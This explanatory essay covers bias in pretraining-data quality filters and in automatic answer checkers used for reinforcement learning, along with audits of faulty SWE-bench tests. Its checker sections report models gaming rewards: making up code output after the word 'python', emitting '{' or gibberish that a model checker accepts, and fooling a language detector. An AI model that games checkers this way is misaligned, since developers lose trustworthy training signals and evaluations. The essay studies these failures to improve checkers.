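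| A mix like GPT-3's | 10% | 37.5 |
| Wikipedia | 10% | 35.7 |
| Articles linked from Reddit | 10% | 34.7 |

The contrasting class was a random web sample in every row, so the differences come from the good set and the cutoff. RefinedWeb, a collection filtered by rules alone, scored 36.9 at the same scale. The comparison is rough because the two projects extracted text from web pages differently, but it suggests that selecting pages that look like Wikipedia may be no better than using no classifier.

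Turki, Sabolčec and colleagues were still using this design in April 2026, in *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection*. They collected up to 100,000 good documents per language, including exam questions, conversations with AI assistants and Wikipedia text, and drew an equal number of pages at random from a web crawl as bad examples. They explicitly assume that such a sample "primarily contains boilerplate, informal prose, or noise". Most people write informal prose, and this design labels it bad along with broken formatting and spam.

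In one version of their method, they train a classifier in the usual way, then use the web pages it scores between the 50th and 75th percentiles as the bad examples for a new classifier. They describe these pages as fluent but of little use. The bad label comes from the first classifier, which already depends on the original assumption, and again nobody marked the pages individually.

### What the score measures

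Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, work out what a classifier of this kind learns. With equal numbers of good documents and web documents to learn from, a perfect classifier would give a document x the score

p_good(x) / (p_good(x) + p_web(x)),

where p_good(x) is the density of text like x in the good set, meaning how common it is there, and p_web(x) is its density in the web sample.

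Suppose text like an encyclopedia entry on a rare mineral has a density of 0.02 in the good set and 0.01 on the web. Its score is 0.02/0.03, or 0.67. Text like a film review has a density of 0.05 in both, so its score is 0.05/0.10, or 0.50. Text like the film review is 2.5 times as common in the good set as text like the mineral entry. It still scores lower because it is also common on the web, so a developer who sets the cutoff at 0.6 would discard it.

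If the good set were a fair sample of all the good writing on the web, scores that penalise common text would still rank pages by their chance of being good, just as job applicants stayed in the right order when the marking was even. But Wikipedia, books and popular articles are not a fair sample. A hypothetical web of 1,000 pages shows what can go wrong.

| Kind of page | Pages | Worth keeping | Share of good set | Score | Score if the good set were a fair sample |
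|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference articles | 50 | 50 | 50% | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| News | 100 | 60 | 45% | 0.82 | 0.75 |
| Personal writing | 100 | 90 | 5% | 0.33 | 0.82 |
| Menus, adverts and spam | 750 | 0 | 0% | 0 | 0 |

A developer who keeps the top 15% gets the reference articles and the news. Of these 150 pages, 110 (73%) are worth keeping, compared with 20% of the unfiltered web. The filter is therefore much better than no filter, even though it discards all 90 good pieces of personal writing and keeps 40 worthless news stories. If the good set were a fair sample, the developer would keep the reference articles and the personal writing, and 93% of the selection would be worth keeping.

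The error comes from uneven marking, as with the two groups of applicants. In this example, a good reference article is 18 times as likely to be in the good set as a good page of personal writing. Removing the good pages from the random sample would not fix this, because the good set would still contain very little personal writing.

### High-school newspapers

Gururangan and colleagues rebuilt GPT-3's filter from OpenAI's description to find out whose writing such a filter discards. They used 80 million words each from Wikipedia, books and linked articles, and 240 million words from Common Crawl. The rebuilt filter correctly distinguished good-set text from web text 91.7% of the time on documents it had not seen.

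They then scored 910,000 articles from 1,410 American high-school newspapers, published between 2010 and 2019. The newspapers are all the same genre, and each can be matched to census data about the area through its school's location. The articles generally scored lower than professional news, as one would expect of amateur work.

Among 10,000 opinion pieces, and after adjusting for other features, those about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored about 35 percentage points higher than those about food, and those about sport scored about 25 points higher than those about food. Using "I", "we" or "you" reduced the score by about 5 points, and doubling an article's length raised it by about 9. A student's short personal column about the school canteen is therefore at a disadvantage, even if it is well written.

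Gururangan and colleagues also compared the average scores of 968 schools in a regression, which estimates the effect of each characteristic with the others held constant. The table gives the significant effects.

| Difference between schools | Effect on average score, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Wholly rural county instead of wholly urban | −6.9 |
| All local adults have a degree instead of none | +5.9 |
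| Local home values twice as high | +1.0 |
| Twice as many students | +0.6 |
| Public school instead of private | +1.5 |

The individual effects are modest. A rise of 17 percentage points in the share of adults with degrees adds one point to a school's average score. But the effects can add up. Suppose one public school has 2,000 students and is in a wholly urban county, where 60% of adults have degrees and homes cost $600,000. Another has 500 students and is in a wholly rural county, where 20% have degrees and homes cost $150,000. The regression predicts a gap of about 12 points between them.

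The regression explains only about 14% of the variation in schools' scores. It is also hard to tell which characteristic matters, because the characteristics tend to occur together and a sample of 968 schools cannot fully separate them. When the researchers added the students' ethnicity to the regression, the effect of home values was no longer significant. When they added the local Republican vote instead, neither home values nor the rural share was significant.

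The school regression does not adjust for subject either. Students in wealthy cities may write more about national politics, which scores well, and less about school events, which score badly. That would explain how a filter with no information about income could give higher scores to articles from wealthier places. Even then, a developer using the filter would discard more articles from poor rural schools.

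### Accuracy, essay grades and literary prizes

A web page has no agreed true class, unlike a borrower, who either repays or defaults. People want different things from writing, so Gururangan and colleagues compared the filter with several existing standards.

The researchers used the filter to score 9,900 articles from news outlets that fact-checkers consider reliable and 7,700 from outlets they consider unreliable. They found no significant difference between the two sets of scores. This is not surprising, since the filter uses only words and short phrases, and a false report can contain the same ones as a true one. A high score therefore does not protect against misinformation in the training data.

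They also scored 12,100 essays from the TOEFL, an English exam for non-native speakers. The filter's scores were only weakly related to the examiners' grades, with a correlation of 0.12, and depended far more on the essay question. After adjusting for grade, essays on whether advertisements exaggerate the quality of products scored about 70 points higher than essays on whether it is best to travel in a group. The travel question tended to bring out personal experiences.

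Among Pulitzer-winning books, non-fiction and novels generally scored well, but poetry and plays scored lower than fan fiction. Prizes are themselves a doubtful standard, since by 2016, 84% of Pulitzers had gone to white authors and 84% to men. Still, the filter agrees poorly with all three standards, which would be odd if it measured quality in general. It is better described as measuring how closely text resembles certain kinds of publication.

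### Whose pages the filters remove

Lucy and colleagues extended the question to 10.3 million websites that have a page describing their creator. They tested ten filters, including a version of GPT-3's, and measured what share of each group of creators' pages would be kept if a developer kept only the top tenth, and what share would be removed if a developer removed only the bottom tenth. If a filter treated all groups alike, both figures would be about 10% for each group.

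The GPT-3 filter put 38% of the pages on news correspondents' sites and 37% of those on game developers' sites in its top tenth. It put 33% of the pages on home inspectors' sites and 24% of those on estate agents' sites in its bottom tenth. A filter based on pages that Wikipedia cites put about a quarter of quilters' and crafters' pages in its bottom tenth. Pages by people in less prestigious occupations tended to get lower scores from all five classifiers and language models built on good sets, though the relationship was small.

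Lucy and colleagues had expected the filters to favour organisations, which can afford editors, but every filter removed fewer pages by individuals than by organisations. Nearly every filter still did so when the researchers compared sites on the same topic. Organisations' pages tended to be shorter and more repetitive. The researchers also found no significant link between a page's score and the wealth of its country. Ordinary people's writing is therefore not always at a disadvantage, at least among people who have their own websites, and topic seems to matter more than status.

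Dialect is another possible source of bias. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) tested 16 automated filters for language, offensiveness or quality on web text in African American Language, a variety of English with its own grammar that many African Americans use. Thirteen of the filters scored it lower than text in the English associated with white Americans. Two of the other three used Wikipedia as a source of good examples, so using formal writing as the good examples does not always produce this bias.

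The result is less certain than it looks because Deas and colleagues used software to identify the dialect. When native speakers checked a sample from another web collection, they found features of the dialect in only 23% of the texts that the software had rated most likely to contain it. Many of the others were lists of search terms and musicians' names, which there is good reason to filter out.

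In *What Are They Filtering Out?* (2025), Stranisci and Hardmeier counted mentions of named people in the text that filters removed. A filter based on Wikipedia removed 15.1% of mentions of Western men and 12.7% of mentions of Western women. One based on articles linked from Reddit removed 44.6% and 33.1%. A blocklist of sexual words instead removed a larger share of mentions of Western women (4.2%) than of Western men (2.3%). Filters for offensive language also make errors. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026), the annotators consulted by Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues would have kept 88.5% of what these filters flagged.

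All these researchers tested published or rebuilt filters. Stranisci and Hardmeier surveyed 55 technical reports on language models and datasets and found that recent reports reveal little about filtering. Outsiders therefore cannot run the same tests on the filters behind most commercial models.

### Why filtering improves benchmark scores

These filters produce better models, at least on standard tests. In a smaller DCLM experiment, the best classifier raised the score from 27.5 to 30.2. Turki and colleagues compared filtered with unfiltered text in French, Spanish and Chinese, and found gains in all three. Nait Saada and colleagues, at Apple and Oxford, set out to explain such gains in a study released in October 2025 and revised in June 2026.

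In one study, researchers built classifiers from five sets of good examples and trained small language models, with 350 million parameters, on the web pages each classifier ranked highest, keeping a smaller and smaller share of them. Accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, generally rose as the filter became stricter. The exception was the classifier built from mathematical pages, whose strictest filter gave worse results, probably because the pages it selected were too specialised.

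The usual explanation is that a strict filter finds web pages that resemble the good set. Nait Saada and colleagues tested this by measuring how well each model predicted the good set. If the explanation were right, the predictions should have kept improving as the filter became stricter. They did so for only one of the five good sets, ARC-Easy. For the other four, predictions got worse once the filter became strict enough, and for two of those, a model trained on a very strict selection predicted the good set worse than a model trained on the unfiltered web.

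The score formula explains how this can happen. Above the cutoff, the filter keeps each kind of page in proportion to how common it is on the web, whatever its share of the good set. In the table of 1,000 pages, the selection is one third reference articles and two thirds news, while the good set is half reference articles, 45% news and 5% personal writing. A model trained on the selection would see no personal writing, so it would predict that part of the good set badly.

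Nait Saada and colleagues found the same pattern in real data. They divided one good set, made up of knowledge-rich web text, into tenths by classifier score. As the filter became stricter, models got steadily better at predicting the top tenth and much worse at predicting the bottom tenth. In effect, the filter also rejects the part of the good set that looks most like the rest of the web.

They argue that this second rejection is useful because the web contains so much noise that documents resembling it are likely to be worse, even when they come from the good set. If so, filtering helps mainly by removing bad text, and much less by finding text like the good examples. Results from a method that matches the good set's proportions more closely support this view. When the good set consisted of instructions and answers, the method produced models that predicted that set better but did worse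 on the science questions.

Another experiment is less convincing. The researchers used a filter to select the top 20% of the web and treated it as a new good set. They then trained a second classifier on that set and used it to select the top 1% of the web. A model trained on the 1% answered 53.8% of the questions correctly, compared with 50.1% for a model trained on the new good set. They take this as evidence that filtered text can be better than unlimited good text. But the good set was itself web text that had passed a fairly loose filter, so the result may only show that a stricter filter works better.

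### How much good writing goes out with the bad

If the gain comes from removing bad text, the negativity assumption does less damage here than the design suggests. Most of a random web sample may be poor, in which case counting all of it as bad is mostly right. Counting all of Monedo's refused applicants as bad was also mostly right, but the assumption did badly there. Monedo, however, also had real defaulters to learn from, while developers of web filters usually have no verified bad pages.

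A developer can filter without a contrasting class by training a small language model on good text alone and keeping the web pages that it predicts well. Li, Fang and colleagues tried this and got a score of 29.0, compared with 27.5 with no such filter and 30.2 with the best classifier. The classifier's extra 1.2 points cannot all be attributed to its contrasting class, because the two methods also used different good text.

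The explanation of the gain concerns the discarded text as a whole, so it leaves open whether particular kinds of writing, such as personal columns or school news, should be discarded. The benchmarks cannot settle this, because they consist largely of exam questions, reading exercises and puzzles. A model could learn much less about family life or a regional dialect and still answer school science questions just as well. Nait Saada and colleagues conclude that this kind of filtering should be seen only as "a way to better align with downstream evaluations".

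They also found that the score does not behave like a scale of quality. They divided web text into bands by score and trained a model on each band. Models trained on middle-scoring text predicted the bottom 30% better than models trained on the bottom 30% itself, as one would expect if the middle were cleaner. But they also predicted the top 5% better than models trained on the top 5%. The researchers suggest that the middle bands may be more varied. When they created bad text by shuffling the words in some documents, training on cleaner text generally helped models predict the dirtier text, in the expected order.

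This result is relevant to Turki and colleagues' decision to treat fairly high-scoring pages as bad examples, which raised average benchmark accuracy in French from 40.9% to 41.7%. They saw a shift of the same size, 0.8 points, in French when they changed the random sample used to train a classifier, so the gain may be due to chance.

A filter can remove too much even when the results are judged by benchmarks. When Turki and colleagues kept 15% of French pages instead of 10%, accuracy rose from 40.6% to 42.1%. In Spanish it rose from 38.6% to 39.0%, too little to mean much. Li, Fang and colleagues found the reverse in English, where keeping 10% beat keeping 15% or 20%. The best cutoff seems to depend on the language, the classifier and the set of good examples, and pages that score just below it may be useful.

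### Changing what counts as good

The most direct remedy is to put more kinds of writing in the good set. Gururangan and colleagues recommend that developers include more genres and more text from people underrepresented in existing collections, and document why they chose each source. In the table of 1,000 pages, raising personal writing from 5% to 45% of the good set is enough to stop the filter from discarding it. But on the real web, nobody knows the right proportions, because nobody knows how much good writing of each kind exists.

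A developer can also remove irrelevant differences between the good set and the web sample. One of Nait Saada and colleagues' good sets contained unusually short documents, so the classifier learned to give short pages higher scores. Changing the lengths in the good set did not solve the problem, but matching the web sample's lengths to the good set's did. GPT-3's filter had the opposite bias and gave longer articles higher scores. Matching might also work for subject, for example by comparing good writing about food with other writing about food. This would stop the classifier from using subject as a shortcut, though differences in style would remain.

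Li, Fang and colleagues found that human judgements of a page's quality had only limited value in identifying text that trains a good model. Their finding concerns benchmark performance, however, and people could still identify which kinds of good writing a filter discards.

FineWeb-Edu, another large web collection, was drawn from FineWeb by using an AI model to score pages for educational value, so its developers did not need to treat a random sample as bad. But Deas and colleagues' software identified African American Language in only 0.0009% of FineWeb-Edu's documents, compared with about 0.03% of FineWeb's. The software's mistakes make both figures unreliable, but a drop of that size suggests that filtering can remove much of everyday writing even when every page is scored individually, if the scores measure only educational value.

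## Automatic checkers: correct AI answers graded as wrong

After a language model has learned to predict text, developers train it further to solve problems. Much of this training is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several answers to a question and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. Paying people to grade millions of answers would be slow and expensive, so a program grades them. For a mathematics problem, it extracts the final answer and compares it with a single reference answer. For a programming task, it runs the model's code against a set of tests. A match or a pass earns a reward of 1, and anything else earns 0.

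*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of the mistakes made by automatic checkers, which it calls verifiers. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, made training with these checkers popular, and most open reasoning models now depend on it.

The reference answer plays the same role as the star on a job application. If it is 1/2 and the model answers 0.5, a checker that compares the two as text will grade a correct answer as wrong. The checker's author can allow for other ways of writing an answer, but the program will still grade any correct form the author did not foresee as wrong, under the negativity assumption. The checker labels answers during training, whereas résumés and photographs are labelled beforehand, so the model can learn to produce whatever the checker accepts.

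### Two error rates

Let r* be the reward the developer intends, 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and let r̃ be the reward the checker gives. Gupta and Joshi define the false-positive rate as

ρ⁺ = P(r̃ = 1 | r* = 0),

the share of wrong answers that the checker accepts, and the false-negative rate as

ρ⁻ = P(r̃ = 0 | r* = 1),

the share of correct answers that it rejects. A wrongly rejected answer is a missed positive, so 1 − ρ⁻ is the labelling rate. Positive-unlabelled learning assumes that ρ⁺ is zero, which is nearly true of checkers that compare answers by fixed rules. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, one rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones. A language model used as a checker rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones.

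If errors depend only on whether the answer is right, a correct answer earns 1 − ρ⁻ on average and a wrong one earns ρ⁺. The difference between them is

J = 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻.

J is 1 for a perfect checker and 0 for one that guesses at random. It is about 0.90 for the rule-based checker and 0.50 for the language model.

### Eight correct answers, two accepted

A common training method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), has the model answer each question several times and compares the answers with each other. Each answer gets an advantage,

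A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / (std(r) + ε),

where r_i is the answer's reward, and the mean and standard deviation cover all the answers to that question. The constant ε is tiny and prevents division by zero. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

Suppose a model gives eight answers, all correct, and the checker accepts two. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433. The two accepted answers each get an advantage of 0.75/0.433 = +1.73, and the other six each get −0.25/0.433 = −0.58. Training therefore makes the model less likely to produce six correct answers because of how they were written, much as training on ImageNet lowers the score of a laptop that appears in a picture but isn't labelled.

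A perfect checker would have given all eight answers a reward of 1, so every advantage would have been zero. Training on the question would not have changed the model, which is reasonable when the model can already solve it. The table adds two other cases with eight answers each.

| Correct answers | Accepted | Advantages with this checker | Advantages with a perfect checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2 | +1.73 accepted, −0.58 rejected | 0 for all |
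| 4 | 2 | +1.73 accepted, −0.58 rejected | +1 correct, −1 wrong |
| 2 | 0 | 0 for all | +1.73 correct, −0.58 wrong |

In the second row, the two correct answers that the checker rejects get the same −0.58 as the four wrong ones. In the last row, the model answers a hard question correctly twice but learns nothing from it.

### When errors slow learning and when they steer it

The effect of these mistakes depends on whether they follow a pattern. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) calls an error random if its probability depends only on whether the answer is right, and systematic if it also depends on something else, such as the answer's format.

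Suppose a checker rejects a random 40% of correct answers and accepts no wrong ones. It will penalise some correct answers in most groups. Over many groups, though, correct answers earn 0.6 on average, however the model writes them, and wrong answers earn 0. The model still learns to be correct, but more slowly. Gupta and Joshi review a theoretical analysis that predicts learning speed is proportional to J.

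Some models can tolerate a lot of random error. In one experiment in the review, researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of questions, which gives a J of only 0.2. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, still improved its MATH-500 score from 4.8% to 72.0%, compared with 75.9% when all the rewards were correct. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when they reversed 30%. Random errors can also reduce a model's final accuracy if training stops early or includes a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

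Egashira and colleagues studied systematic errors by training two small models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, with specific faults built into an otherwise perfect checker. The table shows four of these faults and the percentage of sums the model got right at the end of training. The percentages come from Gupta and Joshi's review.

| Fault in the checker | What the model learned | Result |
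|---|---|---|
| Rejects correct answers containing a common formula marker | To leave out the marker | Delay, then about the same accuracy as with a perfect checker |
| Rejects correct answers in English | To answer in Chinese, or to fool the language detector | A longer delay |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | To start with that word, usually followed by correct working | Stalled at 64.3% |
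| Accepts anything containing "python" | To write code and make up its output | 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a perfect checker |

The checker that rejected English at first rejected nearly every correct answer. A Qwen model then began answering in Chinese, which allowed it to improve at arithmetic. The other model, OLMo, learned to insert repeated English words that made the language detector misclassify its answers. The wrongful rejections mostly delayed learning, but they also steered the models towards unusual ways of writing, which would matter to an English-speaking user even if every sum were right.

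The model can recover this way only if it can find an answer the checker accepts. If a checker rejects every answer in a whole subject, the model gets no useful signal about that subject, however long it trains. The same happened with lower-income loan applicants when the lender never approved any of them.

Accepting wrong answers can do more damage because the model can get full rewards without solving the problem. Once every answer contains "python", every reward is 1 and every advantage is zero, so training no longer favours correct arithmetic. The word "Certainly" did less harm because the models could add it to correct working.

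An error rate measured before training does not predict these results. In another experiment, Egashira and colleagues used a checker that accepted wrong answers close enough to the right one, whether too high or too low. When they limited this to only answers that were too high, or only answers that were too low, the checker accepted fewer wrong answers at the start, but the models ended up less accurate. They suggest that the one-sided rewards pushed the models to overestimate or underestimate.

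### Rejected answers in mathematics

Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *TinyV*, measured how often correct answers were rejected in a collection of more than 250,000 mathematics problems. They had a model answer each problem four times and graded the answers with Prime Verifier, a widely used rule-based checker. It rejected 226,000 answers that were in the required format. Two language models then reviewed these answers, and both judged 87,000 of them (38.5%) to be correct. The researchers checked 200 of those 87,000 by hand and found that the models had misjudged one.

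The figure is a share of the rejected answers, although the paper's abstract describes it as a share of all the model's answers. The false-negative rate, ρ⁻, is much lower. The model gave about a million answers, of which the checker accepted at most about 774,000. If it accepted that many and nearly all were correct, it rejected about 87,000 of 861,000 correct answers, or 10%. The rate would be higher if many of the 774,000 had failed the format check instead.

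The most common cause of these errors was ordinary words in the reference answer or the model's answer. Differences in formatting, such as a missing space, and notation, such as writing a range as an interval instead of an inequality, were the next most common. The errors were spread unevenly across problem sets, and in a set of Chinese school problems, more than half of the rejected answers were correct.

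Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, tested three rule-based checkers on answers from a strong open model. An accepted answer was almost certainly right, but on average the checkers rejected 14% of correct answers, and 22% on a harder collection of problems. A rule-based checker may fail to match 180 minutes with 3 hours, or 90° with 0.5π. On general science questions, one of the checkers accepted only 47% of correct answers.

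Rejections of correct answers also rose as models improved. The checker made by Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, recognised 92% of correct answers from two strong reasoning models, a much lower share than for two weaker models. Huang and colleagues suggest that stronger models solve complicated problems whose answers are harder to match. It is difficult to separate ability from style with only four models, because the two stronger ones were also trained to reason at greater length. If Huang and colleagues are right, though, the labelling rate is lowest on hard problems, where a model has most to learn.

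A study in Gupta and Joshi's review found a larger difference for a checker that worked without reference answers. This checker rejected 49.0% of correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% of those to the easiest quarter. A checker's settings also matter. When reference answers were rewritten in mathematically identical forms, four configurations of common mathematics checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of them.

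Xu and colleagues tested the effect on training with 5,000 difficult questions and eight answers to each. On average, the checker wrongly rejected about a fifth of all answers during training. Early on, it accepted none of the eight answers for about half the questions, but when the language models graded the answers, only about 35% of questions had no correct one. The other 15% were like the last row of the eight-answer table, where the model solves a hard question but learns nothing from it.

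By the end of training, the checker had rejected at least one correct answer for about half of the questions. Xu and colleagues suggest this happened because the model kept trying new ways of writing its answers. The figure includes every question affected so far, so it could only rise, and the increase doesn't show that the checker was getting worse.

### A second opinion from a model

Xu and colleagues trained a small language model, TinyV, to catch correct answers that the rule-based checker rejects. It reviews only the rejected answers, and using it added 6% to the training time. The table compares Qwen2.5-7B trained with and without TinyV.

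| Test | Rule-based checker only | With TinyV |
|---|---|---|
| HardVerify-Math | 58.6% | 68.7% |
| MATH | 72.4% | 73.4% |
| AMC | 44.6% | 43.4% |
| Olympiad | 31.7% | 32.4% |
| Average | 51.8% | 54.5% |

Nearly all of the average gain comes from HardVerify-Math, a set of 250 problems that Xu and colleagues chose because their answers are hard to check. They graded this test with a language model, but used a rule-based checker for the other three. TinyV may therefore help mainly with unusual answers, or the rule-based checker may have hidden some of the improvement on the other tests by rejecting correct answers. The original checker was also known to fail on the training questions, so the gain would probably be smaller with an ordinary set of questions.

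Some developers avoid the problem by training only on questions with simple numerical answers. In the same study, leaving out the harder-to-check questions gave worse results than grading them with the faulty checker. A model trained only on questions with simple numerical answers scored 53.0% on HardVerify-Math, compared with 58.6% for one trained on the harder-to-check questions.

Huang and colleagues combined Hugging Face's rule-based checker with a general-purpose model that had 1.5 billion parameters. This raised the average score on six mathematics tests from 55.0% to 57.3% but lengthened training by about 26%. After they trained the small model specifically to check answers, it recognised 62% of the correct answers that the rules had rejected, up from 49%, and a larger share of the answers it accepted were correct.

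The improved checker made training worse. After about 450 rounds, the rewards rose sharply, but the accuracy of the same answers, as graded by GPT-4o, a larger OpenAI model, fell. The model in training had started answering with a single "{" or a long string of gibberish, which the checker rewarded. Even before that, the model's best average score was only 55.6%.

Huang and colleagues later tried 13 such tricks on a range of checkers. One small general-purpose model accepted 78% of wrong answers that came with a certain kind of explanation. Larger models were usually harder to fool. Checkers that gave a verdict straight away were much harder to fool than those that wrote out their reasoning first. The researchers trained a model with one of these direct checkers, and its rewards stayed close to GPT-4o's grades throughout training.

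Rejecting correct answers mostly delays learning, but a model-based checker can also accept wrong answers, which can stop learning altogether. In an experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, 94% of a model's outputs became the words "Thought Process:" because the checker accepted them. They also say that Xu and colleagues did not report how often TinyV accepts wrong answers.

A developer can also keep the rules and correct the rewards. If errors are random and both error rates are known, the developer can subtract ρ⁺ from each reward and divide by J. If the checker accepts no wrong answers, J is the labelling rate, and the correction is the same division used for the job applicants' scores. The correction has to come after the rewards are compared within the group, because dividing by the standard deviation would otherwise cancel it. It also becomes unreliable when J is small.

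A related method needs only the false-negative rate, which it estimates by sending about 10% of the rejections to a small checking model. This is like assessing a sample of the unmarked job applicants. In a study that Gupta and Joshi review, the method raised accuracy from 20.4% to 31.2% when the researchers had set the checker to reject certain formats. With real checkers, it gained only 1.2 to 2.8 points over ordinary rule-based rewards. Nobody has tried either correction against a fault that a model can exploit.

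### Software tests that expect one solution

A programming task has no single right answer, so its checker runs tests. SWE-bench, released in 2023, takes its tasks from real bug reports and feature requests in 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives the report or request and the code as it was before the original programmer changed it, but not the tests. Its solution must pass the tests that came with the programmer's change and must not break anything that worked before.

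In 2024, OpenAI had three software engineers review each of 1,699 SWE-bench problems and kept 500 that seemed fair as SWE-bench Verified. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a second review of 138 of the 500, chosen because OpenAI's o3 model had not solved them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each problem, and they found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of the 138. OpenAI says the faulty tests reject solutions that work.

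OpenAI audited only the 27.6% of problems that its model often failed, so the figure does not apply to the whole benchmark. It corresponds to 82 of the 500 problems, or 16%. The true share of faulty problems may be higher, because some of the 362 outside the audit could also have faults.

In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that a working solution did not need. One of these problems concerns Pyreverse, a program that draws diagrams of Python code. A user had complained that it ignored type hints, which are notes in the code that state what kind of value a variable holds. For a variable `a` that holds text, the user wanted the diagram to include "a : String".

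The original programmer solved this by adding a function called `get_annotation`. The bug report does not mention that name, but the test file begins by importing the function. Suppose a model puts the same logic in a function called `read_type_hint`. The diagram now shows "a : String", as the user asked. But when the checker runs the test file, Python cannot find `get_annotation` and stops with an import error before running any of the tests, so the checker grades the solution as a failure.

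In another 18.8% of the audited problems, the tests covered work that the description left out. For example, one programmer fixed three faults in a mathematical function at once, but the benchmark's description mentions only one. Models often fixed that one correctly but failed the tests for the other two.

Such tests can favour a model that remembers the original solution. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. One of them required a setting called `edit_only`, which the task description did not clearly specify. The model's written reasoning included the detail that the setting was added to the software in about version 4.1, which suggests that the release notes were in its training data.

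OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, instead. Five months later, in July 2026, it withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of the benchmark's 731 public tasks. An automatic filter flagged 286. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 tasks (27.4%) to be broken, while groups of five engineers judged 249 (34.1%) to be broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken.

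Some of these tasks had tests that passed only a particular implementation, and others had descriptions that omitted requirements or pointed to the wrong behaviour. Some tests accepted incomplete solutions. The engineers considered such lax tests the main fault in 9.4% of all the tasks, while the agents considered them the main fault in 4.1%. Correcting the benchmark would therefore lower some scores and raise others.

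The best models passed 80.3% of SWE-bench Pro, but if no model could pass the 200 broken tasks, the highest possible score would be 72.6%. Lax tests account for some of the difference, but adding the 4.1% of tasks where the agents considered lax tests the main fault would raise the maximum to only 76.7%. Models therefore seem to have passed some tasks with hidden requirements, either by guessing those requirements or by remembering them.

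An independent audit of every task, *swe bench pro is even worse*, classified 15 to 24% as unsolvable, some because the tests required exact class names. OpenAI has not said which tasks it considers broken. In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) objects to this nondisclosure and argues that no one should publish a benchmark score without the results of such audits.

### Training on similar tests

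OpenAI's audits show that the two benchmarks measure models badly, but not that any developer trained a model on faulty tests. But developers build training tasks in much the same way, from past repairs and the tests that came with them.

If the Pyreverse problem were a training task, eight working solutions that didn't use the name `get_annotation` would all earn 0, and the model would learn nothing from them. If one of the eight happened to use the name, it would get an advantage of +2.65 and the other seven would get −0.38, so training would reward the model for guessing a name.

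Two audits suggest that such tasks are common in training data. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) examined 2,265 tasks from SWE-Gym, a collection made for training. Two AI models looked for tests that might reject a correct solution, then wrote an alternative solution and ran the tests on it. The audit found 1,091 tasks (48%) whose tests rejected a working alternative, and both models confirmed 963 of these. A task was counted if its tests rejected even one working alternative, so the figure gives little indication of how often the tests reject working solutions in practice.

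In *Arctic-SWE*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) audited 17,861 training tasks from three other collections. An AI model wrote correct solutions that differed from the original and plausible but wrong ones, then ran the tests on both. The tests were too strict in 17.6% of the tasks and too lax in 30.0%. In another 6.9%, the tests checked reasonable behaviour that the description had left out.

The researchers then trained a small model on 7,500 tasks that had passed the audit, and another copy on 7,500 that had failed it. The first copy did better on SWE-bench Verified at all five points of comparison. In a second experiment, both copies trained on the same 4,889 tasks, but for one copy the researchers replaced lax tests with stricter ones. That copy solved 59.1% of the benchmark's problems after 200 training steps, while the other never got above 55.5% in 350 steps.

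Neither experiment shows how much harm the overly strict tests did. The tasks that failed the first audit included both strict and lax tests, and the second experiment changed only the lax ones. Most of the comparisons also rest on a single training run, and SWE-bench Verified itself has faulty tests. The results do show that lax tests harm training, so a developer who carelessly loosened strict tests could do more harm than the strict tests did.

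Making tests stricter can cause them to reject correct answers. In one study that Gupta and Joshi review, language models wrote tests to repair lax ones, and 61.9% of the new tests rejected even the original programmer's solution. In Liu and colleagues' audit, the collection that used several tests per task had slightly more tasks with overly strict tests than with lax ones, while lax tests were the main problem in a collection that relied on a single test file.

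A developer can also keep the tests and add their missing requirements to the task description. The SWE-Gym audit repaired nearly all its faulty tasks this way. Liu and colleagues added a requirement only when it concerned something a user would notice. They discarded tasks like the Pyreverse one, where the tests depend on how the original programmer wrote the code, because stating that requirement would change the task from fixing a bug to reproducing a particular implementation. Their approach discards more training data but avoids teaching a model that only the original programmer's solution is correct.
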